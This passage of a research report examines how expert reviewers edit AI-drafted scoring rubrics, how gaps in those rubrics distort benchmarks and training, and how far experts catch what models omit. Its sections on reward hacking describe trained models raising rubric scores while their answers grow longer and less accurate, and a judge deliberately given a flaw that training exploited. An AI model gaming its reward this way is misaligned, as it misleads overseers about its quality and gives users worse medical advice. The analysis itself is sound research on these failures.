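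GPT-4's labels were the same in both conditions, but its F1 score rose by 0.32 because the labels of the people checking it moved towards its own. The score rose most on a theme about health education and support, from 0.20 to 0.76. Participants applied another theme, about basing vaccine decisions on data, to 19 of the 200 quotes when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, up from 4.

The participants' labels did not necessarily get worse. People working alone often disagreed about these themes, and some suggestions may have helped participants notice a theme they had overlooked. But evaluating GPT-4 against labels made with its suggestions is partly circular, as is scoring a model on a benchmark rubric that it drafted and experts then approved.

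Agreement between reviewers also becomes less informative. With the suggestions already highlighted, all five participants accepted 38% of GPT-4's themes, compared with 8% when they worked alone. Much of this agreement came from the shared suggestions, which makes it a weaker sign of reliable labels than researchers often take it to be. Two doctors who approve the same draft rubric may likewise agree because they saw the same draft.

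A second model would not have been an independent check either. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (average F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels matched those of the people working alone.

The overlap figures measure how often people accepted GPT-4's suggestions. They do not measure how often people added a theme that GPT-4 had missed, which matters more for rubric review.

### Policy experts and a model's list of topics

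Choi and colleagues come closer to that question, though with only four participants, all specialists in international policy. The participants analysed interviews about AI policy in India, and their first task was to list the topics the interviews covered. Two of them worked alone and then merged their lists. The other two did the same, but started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had proposed.

The unassisted pair ended up with 27 topics and the assisted pair with 12. The assisted pair mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those topics, including policing and surveillance, did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form, and the unassisted pair had considered them important. The experts firmly defended the policing topic, even though it came up in only a small part of the interviews. If only the assisted pair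 had done the work, the final list might well have lacked the policing topic.

This mostly resembles editing a draft rubric. The experts had to produce an open-ended list, started from a model's version, and could add anything to it. But each expert seems to have read a different interview for this task, so the contrast between the pairs may partly come from differences in the interviews and the experts, as well as from the model.

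In the second task, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs of four new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels as suggestions. With suggestions, they worked at 225 words a minute instead of 96. These speeds exclude one expert who was delayed by interruptions. The experts' agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, rose from 44% to 72% when they saw its suggestions.

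The published figures also make it possible to estimate how many labels the experts added themselves. Let $P$ be the share of GPT-4's labels that the expert also chose, and $R$ the share of the expert's labels that GPT-4 had also chosen. For every label from GPT-4, the expert then added

$$P\left(\frac{1}{R}-1\right)$$

labels that GPT-4 had not. Averaged over the four interviews, this comes to about 31 additions per 100 GPT-4 labels when the experts worked alone, and about 19 when they saw its suggestions. The number fell on all four interviews.

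Besides accepting GPT-4's suggestions, the experts became less likely to add topics it had left out, a pattern consistent with omission errors. Not adding a topic is not always a mistake, and four experts are too few to settle the question. Still, they were specialists working in their own field, and they added fewer topics even with a list of all 20 to choose from.

### What carries over to specialists who edit criteria

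Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and most pressed buttons or chose labels. The specialists who review rubrics know far more about their subject, but the mechanics' results suggest that such knowledge helps without removing the problem. Wrong recommendations from decision-support software have also made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though this is evidence of commission errors, not omission errors.

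The two older experiments also match different kinds of review. A researcher with the source paper at hand is like the students with gauges, who had everything they needed but often did not look. The doctor with the lithium rubric is more like the mechanics, so better checking habits would probably help the researcher more than the doctor.

Rubric reviewers may do better than the students because they have more time. The students had seconds to react while also steering, whereas the PPT-Eval reviewers had more than an hour for each rubric. That advantage shrinks in projects with thousands of rubrics and few doctors. Choi and colleagues' experts worked much faster with suggestions, which is the main reason to use a drafter, but they made fewer additions of their own.

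A better draft could help or hinder the review. In the cockpit experiment, students who believed that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. A draft with obvious faults, such as the reversed signs in some HealthBench drafts, might therefore make a doctor more alert, while a tidier draft with the same gap would not.

None of these experiments asked specialists to review a drafted rubric. The closest evidence on that comes from edit logs, which show the criteria reviewers kept, changed, removed or added.

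## How much experts change the drafts they review

Few projects publish records of how experts edited their rubrics. One of the fullest comes from the computer maker ASUS. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to help hospital doctors decide what to do next, using rubric scores as the reward. Four physicians reviewed a sample of model-drafted rubrics, and the team recorded their edits.

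### Drafting from the patient's later record

The team took admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and cut each one at a random point, usually near the middle. The model in training received only the part before the cut, while the drafter, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, received the whole record. The drafter first wrote a question that a doctor might face at that moment, with a reference answer that at least one later event had to support. It then drafted a rubric from the question, the reference answer and the whole record. For example, if doctors changed the dose of an antibiotic the next day, the rubric could require an answer to consider the dose. The prompt forbade criteria that mention later events, since the answering model could not know about them, but Nagar and colleagues found a few such criteria anyway.

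The drafter can see from the later record what a real care team thought worth doing. But the researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so the remaining records mostly describe care that went well and are unlikely to reveal a danger such as lithium poisoning.

### What four physicians changed

Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed rubrics for spine cases, and two family doctors reviewed rubrics for cases that involved obesity. They completed 230 reviews covering 101 patients. These contain about 2,500 decisions on criteria, with a criterion counted twice if two physicians reviewed it. (The paper gives the total as 2,496 in one place and 2,498 in another.)

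The physicians had to mark every drafted criterion as suitable or not suitable. They could also reword, reorder and add criteria. They saw the later record and the drafter's reference answer, which was labelled as AI-written. The interface hid the trained model's answer until they had finished the rubric, but they could still change the rubric after seeing it.

| | Surgeons, spine cases | Family doctors, obesity cases |
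|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 103 | 127 |
| Drafted criteria marked not relevant | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Drafted criteria reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Criteria added, as a share of those drafted | 2.7% | 0% |

These percentages match the log's counts of 38 rewordings and 30 additions. They also imply about 270 rejections, or nine for every criterion added.

Nagar and colleagues attribute the contrast to specialty, saying the surgeons were willing to rewrite while the family doctors treated the draft as a screening list. However, one surgeon made 33 of the 38 rewordings and all 30 additions. The other surgeon reworded five criteria, rejected 51 and added none. With only two reviewers in each specialty, the study can't separate differences between specialties from differences between individuals.

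That surgeon added at least one criterion in 17 of 52 reviews. In 12 of the spine reviews, a new criterion ended up at the top of the list, so the surgeon often considered the missing point the most important one. The additions were familiar points. Eight asked for a clinical examination as the first step, and seven concerned patients recovering from surgery, including the need to prevent blood clots. The second surgeon must have known these things too, so if the two saw many of the same drafts, a lack of knowledge does not explain why only one of them added anything.

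The trained model's answers met 25 of the 30 added criteria. Nagar and colleagues infer that the additions filled gaps in the rubrics and did not expose failures of the model. Their wording also suggests that the surgeon may sometimes have added a criterion after reading a good point in an answer. Criteria added this way would not reveal a warning missing from both the draft rubric and the answer.

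### What the log leaves unclear

The interface neither showed the points nor let the physicians change them, so the lack of weight changes in the log does not mean that the physicians agreed with the weights. Nagar and colleagues suggest that the order in which physicians placed the criteria could show how important they thought each one was.

They report that reordering was almost universal, citing as evidence that 96.1% of the obesity rubrics began with an accuracy criterion after review. But the drafter already listed criteria in a fixed cycle that started with accuracy and went on to completeness, so an unedited rubric would also begin that way. The physicians may have moved criteria further down the list, but the first-position figures cannot show this, except where a new criterion went to the top.

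The rejections are ambiguous as well. The drafts contained 71 criteria with negative points, meant to penalise unsafe behaviour, and the physicians kept only 27 of them (38%), compared with 89% of criteria overall. The physicians may have misunderstood these criteria rather than disagreed with them. The instructions described each criterion as something that "must be present in the answer", and the interface did not show which criteria carried negative points. A penalty for recommending a dangerous drug would therefore have looked like a requirement to recommend it, and a careful doctor would have rejected the criterion.

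The physicians also wrote 387 short reasons. Most explain why the trained model's answer met or failed a criterion, not why the physician changed the rubric, and one family doctor wrote at least 275 of them. Twenty-seven concern the medicines a patient was already taking or the danger of drug interactions, and 24 of those came from the family doctors, who had added no criteria. After reading the reasons, Nagar and colleagues proposed adding an explicit check for drug interactions to the template for drafting rubrics. Each reason was attached to an existing criterion, so those rubrics did touch on the subject, but the doctors' comments helped the team see a weakness that did not show up in the doctors' edits.

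Reviewers may also leave a list short on purpose. The surgeon who made all the additions praised exhaustive answers, because a doctor who misses something can face charges of negligence. One of the family doctors wanted the main point first and fewer low-value tests, because hospitals have limited resources. A reviewer who shares the family doctor's view would have less reason to add criteria.

### Rubrics for code patches at Google

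Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) measured edits differently in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. They studied patches, or small code changes, that an AI system had written to fix bugs. A patch can pass the test that exposed a bug without fixing the bug's cause, so someone has to judge whether it is valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs from the bug report and the correct fix. One developer edited each draft and wrote down the reasons, and a second confirmed both.

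The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, or 88%. To measure how much they changed, the team used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They divided it by the length of the draft:

$$\text{normalised edit distance}=\frac{\text{Levenshtein}(r,\,r_{\text{gold}})}{\text{length}(r)}$$

Here $r$ is the draft and $r_{\text{gold}}$ is the edited rubric. The median was 0.14 and the maximum was 0.7. So most drafts needed some change, but half needed changes of 14% of their length or less.

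Edit distance is a poor guide to an edit's importance. Adding the 54-character criterion "Warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels" to a draft of the median length, 2,004 characters, would give a distance of about 0.03. Deleting a wordy but harmless paragraph could easily give a distance five times as large. The share of drafts modified does not reflect the size of edits at all, so fixing a single term counts as much as rewriting half the rubric. Shi and colleagues also classified the edits, which is more informative. Developers deleted material from 39 rubrics, modified it in 14 and added it to 3. The most common reason for an edit, in 31 rubrics, was to remove requirements that a correct fix did not need.

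The edits made the judge more accurate. With the unedited drafts, its verdicts on 115 patches agreed with the human consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.57 with the edited rubrics. On the 81 patches where three human raters had agreed from the start, it rose from 0.52 to 0.75.

Nearly all of this gain came from accepting more valid patches. The published rates imply the following counts for the 115 patches.

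| | Unedited drafts | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches correctly accepted, out of 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid patches wrongly accepted, out of 71 | 19 | 22 |

Shi and colleagues say the edits corrected errors that had led the judge to accept invalid patches. The share of accepted patches that were valid rose from 60% to 65%, but the judge accepted slightly more invalid patches than before. One would expect this if the developers mostly removed unnecessary requirements and rarely added missing ones.

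The comparison also favours the edited rubrics because the human raters used them too. If an edited rubric lacked a requirement, the raters and the judge might both accept a patch that violated it, and their agreement would make the judge look accurate. The raters also made mistakes in applying the rubrics. In 15 of the 34 cases where they disagreed at first, someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric.

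### Other published rates

Some projects report that experts accept most of what a model proposes. For a Japanese version of *HealthBench*, a model proposed an adapted form of each translated criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that specialists adopted the proposal for 80.7% of criteria, went back to the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two physicians then independently reviewed the results and flagged 5.0% of the adopted proposals and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites. The rewritten criteria may have been harder, but this is some evidence that the specialists were right to accept the model's wording. It does not show that the rubrics were complete, because the criteria came from HealthBench's physicians and the model only adapted them.

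In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, 71 experts examined 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, or about 12 for every 100 criteria. The experts also assessed whether the rubrics covered the task, but the count of recommendations has no category for adding a criterion. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), which tests medical consultations, three experts vote to keep or delete each drafted criterion, and it stays if at least two vote to keep it. They can also comment on its wording or scope. An expert could use a comment to mention a missing criterion, but the experts vote only on those already drafted.

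The table puts the rates side by side. They are not directly comparable, because some count criteria and others count whole rubrics.

| Project | Reviewed | Removed or changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR-voyance, Nagar and colleagues | About 2,500 decisions on criteria | 11% rejected, 1.5% reworded | 1.2% |
| Code patches, Shi and colleagues | 50 rubrics | Deletions in 39, modifications in 14 | Additions in 3 |
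| *JHealthBench-L* | About 1,030 adapted criteria | 14.5% returned to the translation, 4.4% rewritten | Not the task |
| *OfficeTown* | 32,274 criteria | 3,842 recommendations | Not counted |

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of ethical dilemmas in medicine, physicians edited 24 of the 50 model-written case descriptions that the team kept, changing a median of 42% of the words in those 24. A case description is a short story about a patient, and an implausible detail in it is easier to spot than a criterion missing from a rubric.

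### Claims about time saved

The usual argument for model drafts is that editing is faster than writing. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics their method generates, and say this still brings "enormous time-savings" over writing by hand, but they report no measurement of the time saved. They work for Handshake AI, a data company with a commercial interest in this way of working. Gandhi and colleagues also write that model drafts greatly sped up their work on PPT-Eval. They report that people spent 150 hours, but give no figure for writing the same rubrics unaided.

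Shi and colleagues at Google plan a user study to measure the saving. It would compare the effort of editing a rubric with the effort of judging many patches by hand, so it would not show whether editing a rubric is faster than writing one. Any such comparison also has to hold quality constant, because a doctor who approves the three-criterion lithium draft in two minutes has saved time partly by not looking for the fourth criterion.

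### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Reviewers may leave a draft alone because it is good, because they are passive, or because the interface makes changes awkward. For omissions, simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose a draft lacks $g$ criteria on average, and a reviewer notices and adds each one with probability $p$. The average number of additions per review is then

$$a=g\,p$$

The edit log gives only $a$, the average number of criteria added per review. For CLR-voyance, $a$ is 30 additions in 230 reviews, or 0.13. If the physicians caught every omission, only about one criterion was missing for every eight drafts. If they caught one omission in five, the drafts were missing 0.65 criteria each on average, and 0.52 were still missing after review.

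Other evidence suggests that $p$ is well below 1. One surgeon made all the additions, averaging 0.58 per review, while the other three physicians made none. If those additions were worthwhile and the drafts were of similar quality, the others missed a good deal. Automation bias, demonstrated in the cockpit experiments, could explain some of this. In RubricBench, even the best drafting method left out about two human criteria per task. Qwen3-32B had much more to work with, so its drafts probably had fewer gaps, but we can't tell from the edit log how many fewer.

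Shi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the drafts were verbose, not incomplete, because deletions far outnumbered additions in their log. That would follow only if reviewers found missing requirements as easily as unnecessary ones, which is doubtful. The developers reviewing the drafts had the correct fix in front of them, which should have made gaps easier to find than in medicine. But one correct fix may not reveal every way another patch could go wrong.

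Results from automated refinement also cast doubt on the idea that drafts mainly need cutting. Tkachenko and colleagues started with GPT-5.1 drafts of about 21 criteria each. Their software searched for gaps and added about 10 criteria, then removed about 4. They scored how similarly the drafts and experts' rubrics ranked the same answers, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The score rose from 0.364 to 0.395 after the additions and to 0.408 after the removals. The additions contributed more than the cuts, though the gains are small and were reported by the method's developers.

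The review interface can also affect how much experts change. In CLR-voyance, physicians had to give a verdict on every drafted criterion, typically about 11 per case, before moving on. Accepting a criterion took one click, while adding one meant pressing a button at the bottom of the list, writing a statement that tested a single point, and dragging it into place. The instructions asked physicians to add missing criteria, but nothing required them to consider what was missing. One surgeon still added 30, so the interface was at most part of the reason physicians rarely added criteria.

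### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change one part of the review at a time.

| Reason for few additions | Experts who write without a draft | Criteria removed on purpose | Adding made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft is nearly complete | Produce few important criteria that the draft lacks | Reviewers restore most of them | Little change |
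| Reviewers do not notice gaps | Produce more | Reviewers restore few | Little change |
| Adding is too much trouble | Produce more | Reviewers restore few, but may mention the gap if asked | Additions rise |

For the first test, a team would randomly assign similar specialists either to review a draft or to write a rubric from scratch, using the same case material. Other specialists would then rate the importance of each criterion without knowing which group it came from. If the rubrics written from scratch contained important criteria that the reviewed drafts lacked, the reviewers would have missed those gaps.

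At least two people should write a rubric from scratch for each case. With only one, a team could mistake ordinary disagreement between experts for the effect of the draft. Before their main study, Shi and colleagues had three developers each write their own rubrics for the same five bugs and use them to judge 52 patches. Agreement between the three was only 0.31 on a scale like that of Cohen's kappa. Three new people who shared a set of finished rubrics reached 0.66.

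The second test estimates $p$ directly. Suppose a team deletes one important criterion from each of 100 drafts and reviewers restore 25 of them. Then $p$ is about 25%, with a plausible range of roughly 17% to 34%. If the same reviewers also add 0.13 criteria per draft that the model had missed, the drafts originally lacked about 0.52 criteria each, and about 0.39 are still missing after review.

The true number could be higher. The model had written the deleted criteria, so a doctor can probably think of them more easily than something like the lithium interaction, which the model missed. Deleting a criterion may also leave an obvious gap, such as a painkiller rubric that doesn't mention side effects. A better test would use criteria that the blank-page group wrote and the model did not. Those are gaps the model actually left, and the team would only have to count how many the reviewers filled.

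In *iRULER* (2026), the closest existing experiment, people designed rubrics with one of three kinds of feedback from a language model. The kind of feedback affected the quality of the rubrics, as scored by language models, but had no significant effect on the time people took. No group worked without a model's help, so the experiment could not test whether that help saved time or narrowed what people thought of. Most participants had some familiarity with rubrics but were not specialists reviewing criteria in their own field.

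## What a shared gap does in training and benchmarking

A reviewer who approves the lithium draft without adding the fourth criterion is often the last person to read it closely. After that, a model judge applies the rubric to every answer. The gap's effect depends on whether a team uses the rubric to compare models or to train one.

### In a benchmark

A missing criterion raises the scores of every model that tends to fail it, not only the drafter's. For example, a benchmark's reviewed rubrics might average 10 points each and lack criteria worth another 2.

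| Model | Score on the reviewed rubrics | Missing criteria it would meet | Score on complete rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 10% | 68% |
| Y | 78% | 10% | 67% |
| Z | 76% | 60% | 73% |

Models X and Y tend to miss the criteria that the reviewed rubrics omit. Those rubrics overstate both models' scores by 11 to 12 points, so they still rank the two in the correct order. Model Z usually handles the omitted criteria well, so it ranks last on the reviewed rubrics but first on the complete ones.

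If all three models shared the gap equally, the ranking would be right and every score would be too high. The inflated scores matter when people compare them with a fixed threshold. A hospital that required 75% would accept all three models, although none reaches 75% on the complete rubrics.

### In training

Many teams that train on rubrics use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer's score with those of a group of answers, often 16, that the policy wrote to the same question. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the adjusted reward for answer $j$ as

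$$\hat{A}_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_j$ is the answer's rubric score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive adjusted reward more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the patient on lithium. Three leave out the lithium warning, like answer A in the earlier example, and one includes it, like answer B.

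| | Score on the draft | Adjusted reward | Score on the full rubric | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers like A | 100% | +0.58 | 50% | −0.58 |
| One answer like B | 70% | −1.73 | 85% | +1.73 |

Training on the draft rubric makes Answer B, the only answer with the lithium warning, less likely because it leaves out the risk of stomach bleeding. If B had included both warnings, all four answers would have scored 100% on the draft, and training would not have pushed the policy in either direction. The policy learns to drop the lithium warning when something that earns points takes its place, and the missing criterion alone is not enough to cause this.

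Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. If $g_U$ is the training update with a complete rubric and $g_R$ the update with an incomplete one, then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how strongly answer probabilities respond to changes in the policy's parameters $\theta$. The term $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, so training can go further wrong when more weight is missing.

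This is a worst case. The proof uses a smaller quantity, the amount by which the missing points vary between answers, which can be zero. If the policy never mentions lithium, every answer in the group fails the missing criterion, so restoring it would lower all the scores by the same proportion and leave the adjusted rewards unchanged. An omission therefore distorts training most on points that the policy sometimes gets right. Where the policy and the drafter lack the same knowledge, a complete rubric would not be enough, and the policy would also need to see a correct answer.

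### A medical model whose score rose while its answers got worse

In reward hacking, a policy increases its reward without getting better at the task. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied it at the data company Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 12,519 medical questions and ran the same experiment on science questions.

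The rubrics came from a collection of about 110,000 that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produced for *RubricHub* without expert review. Leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, drafted criteria from each question and a reference response. A model then merged the drafts and added harder criteria drawn from two strong answers. Li and colleagues used several models because they expected any single one to have blind spots.

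Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. On medical criteria, the strong judge agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in 92% of cases, and the weak judge agreed in 83%.

With the weak judge, the policy learned to get credit for criteria it had not met. All three panel models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

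The team then compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the starting model on 500 questions. The three models on the judging panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
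|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics listed. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell slightly. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer is more likely to include a listed fact, and almost nothing in the rubrics penalised padding or mistakes.

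The longer answers also contained more false claims, but this seems to be mainly because they made more claims overall. When the team compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria did not have a higher share of false claims.

The result depends partly on how the judges scored answers without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it biases the comparison against the kind of answer the training produced. No doctors compared the answers, and the team trained each version only once.

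The effect was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians. The trained model's score also rose, and the judges without a rubric again rated its answers lower overall, but by only 0.24 points. When both methods produced a clear winner, the rubric favoured the trained model while the judges without it favoured the starting model 33% of the time, compared with 70% for the RubricHub rubrics. HealthBench gives more weight to penalties (22.5%), which fits the explanation, though its questions also differ.

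The experiment shows that a policy can gain points on the listed criteria while unlisted or barely listed qualities get worse. This is closer to a rubric that has no penalty for a flaw than to one that has no criterion for the lithium warning. Training that favours long, complete answers might even add the lithium warning by accident.

### Why a better judge could not fix this

The difference between an answer's reward and its true quality has two parts:

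$$\hat{R}-U=(\hat{R}-R)+(R-U)$$

$\hat{R}$ is the score the judge gives, $R$ is the score an error-free judge would give with the same rubric, and $U$ is the score on a complete rubric. A better judge shrinks the first bracket but cannot change the second, because $R$ and $U$ do not depend on the judge. For answer A in the lithium example, the reward is 50 points too high even though the judge makes no mistakes.

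The judge may well know of the interaction, but no listed criterion asks it to check for the warning.

In the experiment, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. Even with the strong judge, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of science questions.

Two of the three panel models came from the same families as models that had drafted the rubrics, yet they still found fault with the trained model's answers when they could judge them freely. A model may therefore recognise a fault in a finished answer that other models in its family omitted when drafting the rubric.

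### One model family in every role

In several of the projects compared earlier, the same model drafted the rubrics, judged the answers and took the test. Suppose a company also trains a model from the same family. A doctor reviews the draft rubrics, and the company tests the trained model on new questions with rubrics from the same process. The table shows who could catch each of five errors.

| Error | Drafter | Doctor | Judge | Final test |
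|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft requires two weeks of bed rest | Perhaps, on rereading | Yes | No | No |
| The rubric requires the lithium warning, but an answer gets the danger backwards | Does not see the answer | Does not see the answer | Yes, unless it shares the false belief | Only with a different judge |
| The draft lacks the warning, although the model knows of the interaction | Perhaps, on a second attempt | If they think of it | No | No |
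| The draft lacks the warning because the model does not know of the interaction | No | If they think of it | No | No |
| Neither the model nor the doctor knows of the interaction | No | No | No | No |

Only the doctor can catch the fourth error, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors will often miss it. Catching the fifth requires outside knowledge, for example from another specialist or from records of patients who were harmed. The final test does not help with the last three errors because its rubrics are likely to have the same gap, and the policy may learn to score very well on that test.

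A judge from another company mainly helps with the second error. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different families reduced the tendency to favour a judge's own answers, but did not remove it. They also found this tendency stronger on criteria that penalise bad behaviour. So where a rubric does contain the penalties that were scarce in RubricHub, a related judge may apply them too leniently.

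Training can greatly amplify a small flaw in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge a flaw, a bonus for answers that praise themselves. A small Qwen model trained without the bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. With the bonus, it fell to 36.1. Two of the eight combinations of flaw and dataset they tested did not lead to reward hacking, probably because the policy rarely produced the behaviour the flaw rewarded.

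An omission should do less damage than a bonus of this kind, because it does not reward the policy for leaving out the lithium warning. But it is harder to find, because a team with an incomplete rubric has no clean version to compare it with, as Wang and colleagues had for their flawed reward.

### Whether a model scores higher on rubrics its relatives drafted

No known published experiment has had several models draft rubrics, had experts review them, and then tested whether each model scores higher on rubrics drafted by itself or a related model, so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

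The closest evidence comes from studies of models that write test questions. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models wrote texts for translation and also graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first, but its peers agreed on a different ranking. Writing the texts and grading the translations both contributed to this bias, and the two effects reinforced each other. *Silencer* (2025) also measured such a bias, but some models did worse on tests that models had written.

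Two other projects found that models had little or no advantage on tests generated by their own family. *DevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, compared tasks from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Models did not do significantly better on tasks from their own family, and their rankings were almost identical across the three sets of tasks. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports differences of −0.5 points for GPT models, −0.2 for Gemini and +2.0 for Claude on tests from their own families, and interprets these as no advantage.

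The evidence on judges is also mixed. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did, although that average includes each judge's own answers. But in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges using detailed rubrics showed no such preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave Sonnet's answers slightly higher scores, though that comparison had only one model per family.

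Writing a question and writing a rubric are different tasks, so none of this settles the matter. A team could measure the effect directly by having models A and B each draft rubrics for the same questions, with expert review, and scoring both models' answers on both sets. If $S(D,M)$ is the score of model $M$ on rubrics that $D$ drafted, the average advantage is

$$\frac{[S(A,A)-S(B,A)]+[S(B,B)-S(A,B)]}{2}$$

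If A scored 75% on its own rubrics and 66% on B's, and B scored 72% on its own and 64% on A's, the models would score an average of 8.5 points higher on their own rubrics. Averaging the two gaps cancels out differences in how strict the two sets are and how good the two models are.

The rubrics could be incomplete even if the result were zero. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models strongly prefer model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If omissions follow the same pattern, all the models would benefit from the same gaps, and the comparison would not reveal them. The reference has to come from people who have not seen a model's draft, because otherwise it may reflect the model's choices. GPT-4's F1 score, for example, rose because the people labelling the data had seen its suggestions.

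### Imperfect rubrics can still improve a model

A rubric with gaps may still be much better than no rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench questions with rubrics from different sources, then tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench questions with the physicians' rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on general questions and expert questions in science and mathematics, and tested the results on human-written rubrics. The table gives scores out of 100.

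| Source of the reward | Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench | Rezaei and colleagues, general | Rezaei and colleagues, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade from a judge, no rubric | 23.9 | 58.8 | 36.7 |
| Model-written rubrics | 32.0 | 58.8 | 37.1 |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 | 61.0 | 39.2 |

On HealthBench, model-written rubrics worked far better than an overall grade, and they matched physicians' rubrics when the model had a reference answer to draw on. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, the starting model scored 55.4 on the general questions and 33.6 on the expert ones. Model-written rubrics produced about 60% of the improvement over these scores that human-written ones did, and were little or no better than an overall grade. The human-written rubrics had an advantage in this test because the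 same kind of annotators wrote the scoring rubrics. But the human-written rubrics also had gaps, since adding criteria during training improved the results further.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had drafted without reference answers. The policy scored 31.9, about the same as with rubrics from a Qwen model ten times larger, and 34.2 with rubrics from GPT-4o. The policy still learned a good deal from the small model's rubrics, whatever gaps the two models shared.

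Li and colleagues report the largest gains. After training with RubricHub, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5 and 46.7 for the official version of the same Qwen model. Tkachenko and colleagues also report HealthBench gains from better model-written rubrics.

However, these comparisons mostly use one rubric to test the effect of another. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics and also saw HealthBench scores rise, but judges without a rubric thought the answers had become worse. Tests with a fixed answer key avoid this problem. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, Li and colleagues' model scored 58.5%, compared with 51.1% for the official version, so at least some of the improvement is real.

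Both results can be true because an average hides what happens to the missing criteria. Suppose a share $u$ of what matters is missing from a rubric. Training raises performance on the listed part by $g$ points and lowers it on the missing part by $l$. Overall quality changes by

$$(1-u)\,g-u\,l$$

which is positive whenever $u<g/(g+l)$. With a gain of 20 points and a loss of 10, the rubric could miss almost two thirds of what matters and still improve the average. This is a good argument for using imperfect rubrics to train a weak model that has a lot to learn. It is a poor argument when the missing part contains the lithium warning, because better advice about posture does not make up for a poisoning.

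These training comparisons show that model-written rubrics can train a model, sometimes almost as well as human-written ones. None of them includes rubrics that a model drafted and experts then reviewed, so how much expert review adds to the trained model is still unmeasured.

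## Ways to find criteria that both model and expert missed

A reviewer who reads only the draft has to think of missing criteria unprompted. Teams can make these easier to find by giving the reviewer something from outside the draft, such as a list of criteria the expert wrote beforehand or an actual answer with a visible fault. Most published tests of these methods used language models to do the checking, so it is unclear how much the methods would help a specialist.

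### Letting the expert write first

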